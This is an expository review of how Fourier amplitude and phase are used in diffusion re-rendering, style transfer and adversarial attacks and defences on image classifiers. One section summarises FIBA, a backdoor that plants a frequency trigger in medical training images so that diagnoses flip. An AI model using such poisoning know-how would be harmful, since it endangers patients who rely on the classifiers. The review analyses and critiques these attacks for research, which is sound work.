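This is an amplitude swap in which the amplitudes come from static. The result looks like a noisy version of the whitened picture, so the edges are visible from the start. For a picture with a 1/f spectrum, the swap formula gives a correlation of about 0.50 between this "noise" and the original before the network has processed it.

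A cutoff frequency, $r$, sets how strictly the model keeps the picture's layout. Gratings below the cutoff get the picture's phases, and above it the phases change gradually to those of the noise. The models that Zeng and colleagues adapted work on a compressed grid of numbers, which a decoder turns into pixels, so the phases are those of the grid. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the smallest of the models, uses a 64 by 64 grid for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. On that grid, a cutoff of 10 fixes the phases of about 8 percent of the gratings, and a cutoff of 30 fixes about 69 percent.

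In a test on 1,000 pictures, a higher cutoff improved alignment with the original but made the results less photorealistic. This suggests that the phases of a game picture carry some of what makes it look like a game.

Zeng and colleagues write that the trained model always generates pictures with the same phases as the input. This would be true of a perfect network with no cutoff, because the change it must learn at each frequency is $(A_\epsilon-A_I)e^{i\varphi_I}$, where $A_I$ is the picture's own amplitude. But a real network only approximates this change, and no later step corrects the phases of its output.

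Preserving phase exactly would also be a serious handicap, because a model has to change some of the phases to repaint a scene convincingly. If two pictures share every phase, one is the other passed through a single zero-phase filter, which treats all parts of the picture alike. Such a filter cannot add grain to the road and leave the sky smooth.

### Re-rendered scenes and driving

Zeng and colleagues tested photorealistic re-rendering on 5,000 pictures from about 200 computer-generated scenes. They measured realism with CLIP, dividing each result's similarity to the words "photo, camera captured, picture, photorealistic" by its similarity to "game, render, cartoon, unreal". They measured alignment by using the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare depth maps, which estimate how far away each part of a scene is. SSIM is 1 for identical maps.

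| Measure | Input | ControlNet-Tile | SDEdit | NeuralRemaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.949 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 1.001 |
| SSIM of depth maps | – | 0.878 | 0.888 | 0.898 |
| Relative depth error | – | 0.594 | 0.494 | 0.457 |

ControlNet adds a second network to convey the layout, and SDEdit adds some noise to the picture and then removes it under a new prompt. NeuralRemaster did best on all three measures, by modest margins. All three methods used models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

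In artistic restyling, the method scored about the same as the earlier Plug-and-Play, with 1.471 against 1.473 for style and a depth SSIM of 0.850 for both. ControlNet kept the layout best (0.883) but changed the style least.

The largest gain was in driving. Zeng and colleagues recorded 5.5 hours of video in the CARLA driving simulator, re-rendered it, and trained a planner on the result. The planner is a network that predicts a car's path over the next four seconds. They tested it on real footage from the self-driving company Waymo and measured how far its predicted path was from the path driven, both on average and at the end of the four seconds. Training on re-rendered video instead of unaltered CARLA video reduced these errors by up to 50 percent, without any training on Waymo video.

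Zeng and colleagues report that their video kept road boundaries and vehicle shapes consistent from frame to frame, whereas video from Cosmos-Transfer2.5, Nvidia's re-rendering model, had distorted trees and other artefacts. The stable layout may have helped the planner. But they didn't try a plain amplitude exchange, which had already helped segmentation networks trained on video game images work on real street scenes, so it isn't clear how much of the gain requires a diffusion model. The test also compared the planner's predictions with one recorded path instead of letting it drive, so a safe alternative route would have counted as an error.

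### Style transfer without training

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Fourier Phase Diffusion for Style Transfer*, insert phases into a ready-made diffusion model. The user supplies a photograph and a description of a style. Generation takes 30 steps, and the program intervenes at the second, fifth and eighth:

1. Estimate the finished picture from the current noisy one.
2. Average the estimate's amplitudes with the photograph's, and combine them with the photograph's phases.
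3. Adjust the mean and spread of each channel to match the estimate.
4. Add 0.5 times this picture to 0.7 times the estimate, and continue from there.

Intervening at every early step gave worse pictures. Zhang and colleagues explain that each intervention produces something unlike the pictures the model has learned to make, and that the model needs several steps to recover. Giving more weight to the picture with the photograph's phases produced visible artefacts.

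They also feed the photograph's features into the network throughout generation, because later steps can otherwise add things unrelated to the photograph. In their printed examples, the features alone preserved the subject, such as a cat or a flower, but its form still differed from the photograph. Adding the phases made the form match. So the phases mainly supplied the layout, and the features helped preserve the object's identity. None of the examples uses the phases without the features, so they don't show how much content the phases can preserve on their own.

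In a survey of 50 people, the method was more popular than five others. Its SSIM with the original photographs was 0.515, the second highest after 0.575 for a method called Artist, whose pictures were nearly identical to the photographs.

### Amplitude and the statistics of style

The association between amplitude and style has some mathematical basis. Many style-transfer programs summarise style with a Gram matrix. Each channel in a network's layer maps one filter's responses across the picture, and each entry in the matrix multiplies two of these maps position by position and adds up the products. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Style Spectroscope*, used Parseval's theorem to write the entry for channels $a$ and $b$ as

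$$G_{ab}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}|F_a||F_b|\cos(\varphi_a-\varphi_b)$$

On the diagonal, where $a=b$, the cosine is 1 and only the amplitudes matter. Every other entry also depends on the difference in phase between two channels. In a layer with 512 channels, 512 of the matrix's 131,328 distinct entries are on the diagonal. Amplitudes therefore determine how strongly each filter responds overall, but not which filters respond in the same places. A painting whose red areas all have vertical brushstrokes could have the same amplitudes in every channel as one whose red areas are smooth.

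Jin and colleagues also showed that, for given amplitudes, the content loss used in style transfer (the squared difference between two sets of feature maps) is smallest when the phases of the two sets match. This follows from the same algebra as the correlation formula for swaps, so it doesn't show that phase is connected to meaning either.

Changes in phase help to explain why some style-transfer methods distort pictures. AdaIN gives each channel a new mean and multiplies its variation by a positive number, which leaves the phases of its gratings unchanged. WCT mixes the channels together, which changes their phases. When Jin and colleagues restored the original phases after WCT, the output's structural similarity (SSIM) to the photograph rose from 0.234 to 0.251. For a variant called LinearWCT, it rose from 0.378 to 0.427. But AdaIN scored only 0.307, lower than LinearWCT even before the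 phases were restored, so other differences between the methods evidently matter more than phase.

### The same layout with a different object

A generated picture can keep the layout of a reference picture while showing a different subject. *PTDiffusion* (Gao, Yang and Liu, 2025) uses this to make optical illusions. It inserts the phases of a reference picture, such as a face, while a diffusion model generates a scene from a prompt such as "forest path, oil painting". It replaces all the phases during the first 40 percent of the steps, gradually reduces the replacement over the next 20 percent, and then stops replacing them. The result looks like a forest path close up and like a face from further away, where the fine gratings are too small to see.

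A setting in the program controls how clearly the hidden picture shows. When Gao and colleagues raised it, structural similarity to the reference increased from 0.880 to 0.926, while the CLIP score, which measures how well the result matches the prompt, fell only from 0.309 to 0.293. The six competing methods they tested had CLIP scores between 0.23 and 0.29, so these pictures matched their prompts at least as well while keeping much of the reference's structure.

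This is consistent with the recognition claim for ordinary amplitude swaps. A swap combines only two pictures, whereas a diffusion model also uses the prompt and what it learned in training. It can turn the dark curve of an eyebrow into a branch by adding bark and leaves around it. Those additions change the fine phases, which the program no longer holds fixed in the later steps.

Whether content survives therefore depends on the prompt as well as the phases. *Frequency Guided Diffusion for Training Free Text Driven Image Translation* (2025) gives examples of two kinds of edit. One changes a watercolour cat into a watercolour panda, and the other keeps the animal, changing a sketch of a cat into a watercolour with the same outline.

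The measurements in *NeuralRemaster* can't detect this kind of change. If re-rendering a street turned a red traffic light green but kept all the buildings at the right distances, the depth map would be the same. The video would then show a car stopping at a green light, and a planner trained on it could learn to do the same. To test whether content survives re-rendering, researchers would need people or a reliable program to label the objects before and after.

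### Ringing, leakage and local phases

*Wavelet Phase Diffusion for Structurally and Semantically Consistent Sim-to-Real Translation* (2026) argues against holding the phases of a global transform fixed. If a program changes the amplitudes in a picture of a dark car on a pale road, the gratings that form the car's outline no longer cancel on the road beside it. The remainder appears as ripples along the edge, called ringing, or as traces of one object's texture on its neighbour, called leakage. According to the paper, these artefacts damage the scene's structure and meaning.

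To address this, it keeps the phases of localised wavelets instead, using a dual-tree complex wavelet packet transform. *Complex Wavelet-Based Sinogram Segmentation for Metal Artifact Reduction in Cone-Beam CT* (2026), which applies a related transform to medical scans, explains that the dual tree runs two wavelet decompositions in parallel and treats their outputs as the real and imaginary parts of complex coefficients. Each coefficient therefore has a phase. Because the wavelets are localised, changing those on the car has little effect on the road. The program can also make a single object photorealistic and leave its surroundings as they were.

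The method also replaces the coarsest part of the transform with random values, because that part carries the simulator's artificial lighting. Zeng and colleagues instead always keep the coarsest phases. If randomising the coarsest part makes the result more realistic, that part carries appearance as well as layout, which counts against the view that phase carries only structure.

*Wavelet Phase Diffusion* reports better realism and semantic consistency than earlier methods when turning synthetic street scenes into photographs, with competitive structural alignment. On CARLA video, the method reduced a planner's average error by 5.4 percent and its final error by 5.1 percent. The planner was a vision-language model, so these figures aren't comparable with the 50 percent in *NeuralRemaster*. The paper's model files include an image model trained without the low-frequency change, which other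 researchers could use to test the effect of that change separately.

Keeping local phases while randomising local amplitudes discards more content than doing the same with global phases and amplitudes, because local amplitudes alone can be enough to rebuild a picture. The diffusion model then has to supply what is missing.

### Other side effects of changing amplitudes

Amplitude edits, with or without a neural network, can also push pixel values outside the range that an image file can store, usually 0 to 255. For example, if a picture's pixel values follow a bell curve with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 50, about 1 percent of them fall outside the range. If the new amplitudes raise the standard deviation to 70, about 7 percent do. Most programs clip these values to 0 or 255, which changes phases as well as amplitudes, so the saved picture no longer has exactly the phases that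 the edit was meant to preserve. Compressing the whole range of values to fit avoids this but lowers contrast.

The discrete transform also treats a picture as if its opposite edges touched. A Gaussian blur applied through the transform takes almost half the value of each pixel in the bottom row from the top of the picture, so a bright sky leaves a pale band along the ground. The jump in brightness between the two edges adds strong amplitudes along one axis of the spectrum, and swapping amplitudes transfers these to the other picture. Adding a mirrored copy of the picture before the transform removes the jump, and the program can crop out the copy afterwards.

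Colours shift when a program edits the red, green and blue channels separately. A grey wall has equal values in all three channels, so giving each channel different amplitudes tints the wall and adds coloured fringes to its edges. Zhang and colleagues saw colour artefacts of this kind, so they match the mean and spread of each channel. This corrects an overall tint, but one multiplier per channel can't remove fringes that vary from place to place. Multiplying a given grating by the same number in all three channels keeps a grey picture grey.

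Finally, a swap amplifies noise wherever the original amplitude was close to zero. For two pictures with the same average power and independent Rayleigh amplitudes, the chance that a swap multiplies a grating by more than $m$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+m^2}$$

so about 1 percent of gratings become more than ten times stronger. For blurred pictures the effect is far worse. Take a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels with a 1/f spectrum and a standard deviation of 50, and blur it with a Gaussian two pixels wide. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers then adds more to each grating above about 63 cycles than the scene does. A swap with a sharp photograph restores those gratings to full strength with phases that are mostly rounding error, which covers the picture in noise with a standard deviation of about 19 grey levels. Capping the multiplier prevents most of this, and so does restricting the swap to coarse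 gratings, as Yang and Soatto did for street scenes.

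## 2020 to 2026: adversarial attacks and defences that treat amplitude and phase separately

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that a neural network misreads it, although people still see the same content. For example, a few faint changes to a photograph of a cat might make a network answer "lorry". A program can check at once that the network is wrong, but finding out what people see takes people, so researchers usually limit the size of the change instead. In the standard definition, which *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (2022) uses, a picture $x'$ is an adversarial version of $x$ if

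$$C(x')\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad d(x,x')\le\epsilon$$

Here $C(x')$ is the network's answer, $y$ is the correct label, $d$ measures the distance between the two pictures, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that distance.

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, test defences against attacks with typical limits. An attack may change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 grey levels in the small CIFAR-10 pictures, or 4 in ImageNet photographs. Another CIFAR-10 limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes at 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

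The recognition claim appeals to designers because it seems to permit much larger changes. If people recognise a picture whatever its amplitudes, an attacker can keep the phases and change the amplitudes freely, and the result still counts as an adversarial example. A defender can do the same to make training pictures more varied without relabelling them. Both still have to show that people would give the altered pictures the same labels. Intact phases don't guarantee this, since a strong Gaussian blur preserves every phase but erases small print.

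### How much an amplitude change alters the pixels

Suppose a program multiplies every amplitude except the zero-frequency term by $1+e(u,v)$, where $e$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. By Parseval's theorem, the mean squared change to a pixel is

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(x'-x)^2=\frac{1}{(HW)^2}\sum_{u,v}e^2|F|^2\;\le\;0.1^2\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the picture's root-mean-square contrast. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.02, or about 5 of 255 grey levels.

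Single pixels can change more than that. If all the amplitudes rise by 10 percent, a pixel that was 0.5 brighter than the average brightens by 0.05, or 13 grey levels. If the program instead raises half the amplitudes at random and lowers the rest, the change looks like noise, and roughly 12 percent of pixels change by more than 8 levels. A program could also concentrate the change in one place by choosing which gratings to strengthen. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with a 1/f spectrum, amplitude changes of 10 percent are enough in principle to turn a single black pixel white.

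So even a 10 percent change can exceed the usual limits. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and a root-mean-square change of 0.02 across them gives a distance of 1.1, more than twice the limit of 0.5. Few people would notice a 10 percent rise in contrast. Distance limits therefore exclude some harmless changes, which is a fair reason to look for a better rule.

A full swap is far outside the limits. These are the root-mean-square changes for a picture with a contrast of 0.2:

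| Change | Grey levels |
|---|---|
| Every amplitude up or down by 10 percent | 5 |
| Every phase shifted by 0.1 radians (about 6°) either way | 5 |
| Amplitudes from another picture with the same average spectrum | 33 |
| Every phase shifted by 1 radian (about 57°) either way | 49 |
| Random phases | 72 |

### Checking labels with observers

Even small pixel changes can alter what people see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, changing pixel values by at most 8 grey levels. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network misclassified. A picture counted as still fitting its original label if two of the four chose that label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures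 no longer fitted their labels. For 39 percent of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

The three people, all members of the research team, were right about 64 percent of the time on the attacked pictures and much more often on the unaltered versions. The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, and the attacks targeted an unusually robust network, which tends to make them more visible to people. The proportion of invalid pictures could be quite different elsewhere. But if changes of 8 grey levels can make a horse look like something else, a designer who allows changes of 33 can't assume the label still applies.

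Checking whether adversarial pictures still match their original labels can be simple. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) had three crowd workers choose a label from a list for each of 4,800 adversarial pictures. The majority vote matched the original label for 99.7 percent of pictures with changes to fine detail and 98.7 percent of those with coarser changes to style. An image generator made these pictures, but the same test would work for pictures made by swapping amplitudes.

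*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets two separate conditions for an attack. People must give the altered picture the same label as the original, and they must not find it noticeably more artificial than real pictures. The study tested only the second condition. Its 346 participants rated real and attacked photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). The researchers allowed an average difference of 0.2 between the two, and all six attacks failed this test. The most convincing attack averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment.

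Automated scores were a poor substitute for these ratings. A ranking that combined eight such scores put the attack that people found most obvious in first place. Even the measure that agreed best with people rarely correlated above 0.3 with their ratings of individual pictures. These results do not show that the attacks changed how people would label the pictures, because people may think that a bright red lizard looks edited and still call it a lizard.

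The statistics in *SCOOTER* would also suit a study of labels. Fazlija and colleagues set a tolerance in advance and conclude that two kinds of picture are equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, since the study may have been too small to detect one. To test amplitude changes, each observer would label only one version of a picture, original or altered, because anyone who has seen the original knows the answer. If observers label 100 altered pictures without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. With 1,000 pictures, it could still be 0.3 percent.

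Viewing time matters too, since people who can name a swapped picture when given plenty of time may be unable to after a brief glimpse. For medical pictures, the observers would have to be clinicians.

### Attacks on amplitude and hidden triggers

Some researchers have described large changes as content-preserving without testing human observers. In 2019, Yin and colleagues added a single strong grating to ImageNet photographs. Some gratings reduced classification accuracy to below 10 percent, yet the researchers wrote that the pictures kept their semantics. The grating produced a root-mean-square change of roughly 16 to 27 grey levels, depending on whether their figure for its strength covers the three colour channels together or each one separately. People can probably still recognise a photograph through regular stripes, but the paper shows this only with examples.

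In *FIBA*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) studied backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a network's training images so that the network works normally except on images containing a hidden trigger. Their trigger blends some of another image's low-frequency amplitudes into a medical image and leaves the medical image's phases unchanged. They argued that this preserves the meaning of every pixel, based on the usual view of amplitude and phase.

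The network gave the attacker's chosen diagnosis for 99.5 percent of skin lesion photographs with the trigger, while its accuracy on photographs without it fell only from 86.2 to 85.4 percent. In kidney scans, the attack made the network label 71 percent of tumour pixels as healthy organ. In videos from inside the body, the attack succeeded for only 17 percent of the targeted objects.

It isn't clear that preserving the phases made much difference. A cruder trigger, which blends the pixels of a second picture into the scan and so changes phases too, succeeded for 68 percent of tumour pixels, and the results for both this trigger and the phase-preserving one varied by five or six points between runs. A trigger that warped the scan succeeded for only 22 percent. Keeping structures in place seems to matter for this task, but blending pixels does that too.

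Feng and colleagues judged the trigger's stealth from printed examples and from automatic defences that failed to detect it, and they report no test with clinicians. Stronger blending left abnormal shadows in their kidney scans, which a radiologist might read as findings, so changing amplitude may not always preserve content. Showing that the labels were still correct would require radiologists to outline the tumours in the altered scans without seeing the originals.

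More recent attacks don't rely on this freedom. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, attacked amplitudes, phases and pixels, separately and together, but penalised each attack for moving the picture away from the original. The resulting changes were mostly in the fine gratings with ResNet-50, but mostly in the middle and coarse ones with two transformer networks. So which gratings an attack changes most depends on the network as well as on the picture.

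They then tested purification, a defence that adds noise to a suspect picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the attack. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack by up to 772 percent in relative terms, which implies that accuracy had been below 12 percent before purification. It also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked pictures by an average of 8.6 percent.

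### What adversarial noise does to each spectrum

*SpectralDefense* (2021) trained separate attack detectors on the amplitudes and phases of small images, because adversarial changes that look random in the pixels can be systematic in the spectrum. Pei and colleagues measured these changes in 512 ImageNet photographs, using five networks and several attacks. The percentage change in amplitude and the change in phase both rose fairly steadily from low to high spatial frequencies.

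Much of this pattern probably comes from the photographs. An added wave changes a weak grating proportionally more than a strong one, and fine gratings are weak in photographs. Ordinary random noise would therefore produce rising curves too. (Their formula for phase also overstates some changes, because it treats angles of 1 and 359 degrees as 358 degrees apart.)

The pattern is useful for a defence whatever its cause, because it means that an attacked picture's coarse gratings are still close to the originals. Ordinary purification damages them anyway, since it adds noise at every frequency. Pei and colleagues' method, FreqPure, puts them back:

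1. Add noise to the suspect picture and start removing it with a diffusion model.
2. At each step, estimate the finished picture.
3. Replace the estimate's coarsest amplitudes with those of the suspect picture.
4. Move the estimate's coarsest phases to within a small range of the suspect picture's phases.
5. Continue from the corrected estimate.

The best settings on CIFAR-10 kept very little of the suspect picture: 25 of its 1,024 amplitudes for each colour, and nine phases to within 0.2 radians. But in a picture with a 1/f spectrum, those 25 amplitudes include about 44 percent of the contrast energy. Pei and colleagues also tested the two corrections separately, using a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack:

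| What the method keeps | Accuracy on unattacked pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.8% | 71.7% |
| Coarse amplitudes | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Coarse phases | 91.4% | 76.2% |
| Both | 92.2% | 77.4% |

Under attack, keeping the amplitudes helped at least as much as keeping the phases. The 1.2-point difference is about six of 512 pictures, so it may be chance, but the result doesn't suggest that amplitude can be discarded. The coarse amplitudes may help because they contain information about the object, or because the phases need suitable amplitudes to form clean edges.

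FreqPure's ranking against other defences depends on the dataset. Under PGD, an attack that alters an image in many small steps, it scored 59.8 percent on ImageNet, compared with 56.5 percent for the next best method. Under the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10, it scored 59.4 percent, while adversarial training (training the network on attacked images) scored 66.0 percent.

Pei and colleagues support their claim that their method preserves a picture's content with examples and similarity scores from two networks, DINO and CLIP. The DINO score for attacked pictures after purification was 0.877, against 0.822 for the next best method, and the CLIP scores were almost equal. They report no test with human observers. ImageNet has separate categories for many breeds of dog, so a diffusion model could change a dog's breed, and therefore its category, and still produce a very similar picture.

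### Restoring the clean phases or the clean amplitudes

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-Aware Prompting*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced either the phases or the amplitudes of attacked images with those of the clean originals.

| Network | Attacked pictures | With clean phases | With clean amplitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 47.8% | 13.4% |
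| Adversarial training | 46.8% | 69.0% | 70.1% |

For the ordinary network, most of the damage was in the phases. This is hard to reconcile with the view that networks rely on amplitude and people on phase. For the adversarially trained network, restoring the amplitude helped about as much as restoring the phase.

The ordinary network's score of 47.8 percent also shows that changing amplitude alone can mislead a network badly, because those pictures had exactly the right phases and took only their amplitudes from the attack. The change was probably small enough for people to overlook. An attack can't change a grating's amplitude by more than the strength of the wave it adds, so if no pixel in the attacked picture had moved by more than 8 levels, the root-mean-square change from the amplitudes alone was also at most 8 levels.

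The defence in the same paper adds learned patterns, called prompts, to a picture's phases and amplitudes before the network processes it. Each category has its own pair of prompts, and the program picks the pair for the category the network first predicts. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ordinary network's accuracy against AutoAttack from 0 to 37.3 percent, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 94.8 to 87.1 percent. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack rose from 44.9 to 52.3 percent, with no loss on clean pictures.

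Training also sets a weight for the amplitude prompts. For the ordinary network this weight ended at zero, so the finished defence changed only phases. That is not strong evidence that amplitude is unimportant, because the update rule exaggerates small differences. Every five rounds of training, it multiplies the weight by the accuracy with amplitude prompts divided by the accuracy with phase prompts. If that ratio stayed at 0.8, 20 updates would shrink the weight to about 1 percent of its starting value.

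Xu and colleagues also retrained the defence to resist attackers who know the prompts, then tested it against them. The ordinary network scored 28.0 percent against a 20-step attack and 17.6 percent against a 40-step one, so a longer attack might well have lowered its score further. The adversarially trained network scored 47.9 and 47.0 percent, so most of the reliable protection seems to come from adversarial training.

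### Training on altered phases

Researchers who train networks on altered spectra have mostly kept the phases and changed the amplitudes, as in Amplitude-Phase Recombination. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023) trained classifiers on pictures with their original phases and either constant amplitudes or amplitudes taken from other pictures, and concluded that phase contains most of the semantic information needed for classification. In *PhaseAT*, Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues (2026) instead change the phases while keeping the amplitudes and the label.

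PhaseAT separates a medical image's brightness from its colour and applies the Fourier transform only to the brightness. In five steps, it shifts the phases in whichever direction increases the network's error, with the largest shifts for the phases that affect the error most. Each step moves a phase by at most 0.2 radians, so no phase moves by more than 1 radian in total. The network then trains on both the original and the altered image.

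One test used microscope pictures of tissue from five hospitals. The researchers trained networks on pictures from four hospitals and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each hospital in turn.

| Change during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.9% |
| Amplitudes, in the direction that increases the error | 77.9% |
| Phases and amplitudes, in that direction | 78.5% |
| An earlier method based on random amplitudes | 81.6% |
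| Random phase shifts | 81.9% |
| PhaseAT | 85.7% |
| PhaseAT with equally large steps for every phase | 56.5% |

On retinal photographs graded for diabetic damage, average accuracy rose from 51.8 to 58.1 percent. PhaseAT's advantage over other methods was smaller when the network trained on images from a single hospital. In the case with the largest gain, average accuracy on images from the other hospitals rose from 52.1 to 74.3 percent, but the method based on random amplitudes reached 72.1 percent.

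The gains suggest that moderate phase changes can leave the label intact, since this training should have done harm if the label depended on the exact phases. This fits people's ability to spot animals despite phase offsets of up to 90 degrees. Random changes to either phase or amplitude helped by about four points on these tissue images, which is evidence against treating phase as content that a program must never change and amplitude as style that it can change freely.

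The failure in the last row suggests there is a limit. With equally large steps, every phase can reach the full shift of 1 radian, and the altered brightness then correlates with the original at only 0.54. Random shifts spread evenly over the same range would leave a correlation of 0.84. The altered pictures may no longer have shown the tissue clearly enough for their labels to be correct, or they may have been too hard to learn from.

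Pathologists and eye doctors could help to tell these explanations apart by labelling the altered pictures, but Sharshar and colleagues report no such check. Higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that the labels stayed correct, because a network can benefit from varied training pictures even if a few labels are wrong. The retina photographs would be the harder test, because early diabetic damage can appear as red dots only a few pixels wide. A phase change could blur one of those dots or create a new one and still leave the retina recognisable.
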